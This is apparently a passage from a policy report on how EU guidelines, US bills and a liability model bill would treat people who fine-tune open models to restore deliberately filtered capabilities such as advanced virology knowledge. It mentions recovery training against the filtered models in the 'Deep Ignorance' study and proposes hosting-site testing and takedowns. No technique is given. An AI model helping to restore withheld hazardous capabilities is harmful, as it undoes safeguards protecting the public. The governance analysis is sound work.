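Under the EU guidelines, anyone who modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ operations.

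Recovery training falls far below the one-third threshold. Even the long attempt to restore the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* would have needed roughly 600 times as much training to reach it.

However, the threshold is only an indication. The guidelines' underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes what the model can do or the systemic risk it poses, and restoring advanced virology knowledge could do that with very little computing. The European Commission might therefore try to treat the person who restored it as a provider. That seems unlikely at present, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed the one-third threshold.

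The guidelines aren't legally binding, and the Commission says its approach may change. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Commission issued guidelines on general-purpose models in 2026, but Mayer Brown's summary doesn't mention a change to the rule on modifiers. A computing threshold is a poor fit for stripped releases. A better rule would depend on whether the modification restored a capability that the original developer had deliberately withheld and declared.

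Even that rule might leave out many of the people who matter. The EU duties apply to those who supply a model as part of a commercial activity, even for free, so a hobbyist who uploads a restored copy may have no such duties. In the United States, the version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 focused on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), so an individual volunteer would probably have had no duties under it.

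A model bill on liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, is broader. It would count anyone who fine-tunes a frontier model for resale as a distributor, and anyone who uses such a model or makes it available to others as a deployer. It might therefore cover someone who shared a restored copy for free.

An anonymous uploader would be hard to find under any of these rules. Hosting sites and cloud companies are easier to reach, and MacCarthy argues that the government could ban them from carrying dangerous models. If a developer declared what it withheld and published a test for it, a hosting site could test modified copies and take down any that had regained the withheld capability. This wouldn't stop someone from restoring the capability in private, but it would make a restored copy harder for everyone else to find.
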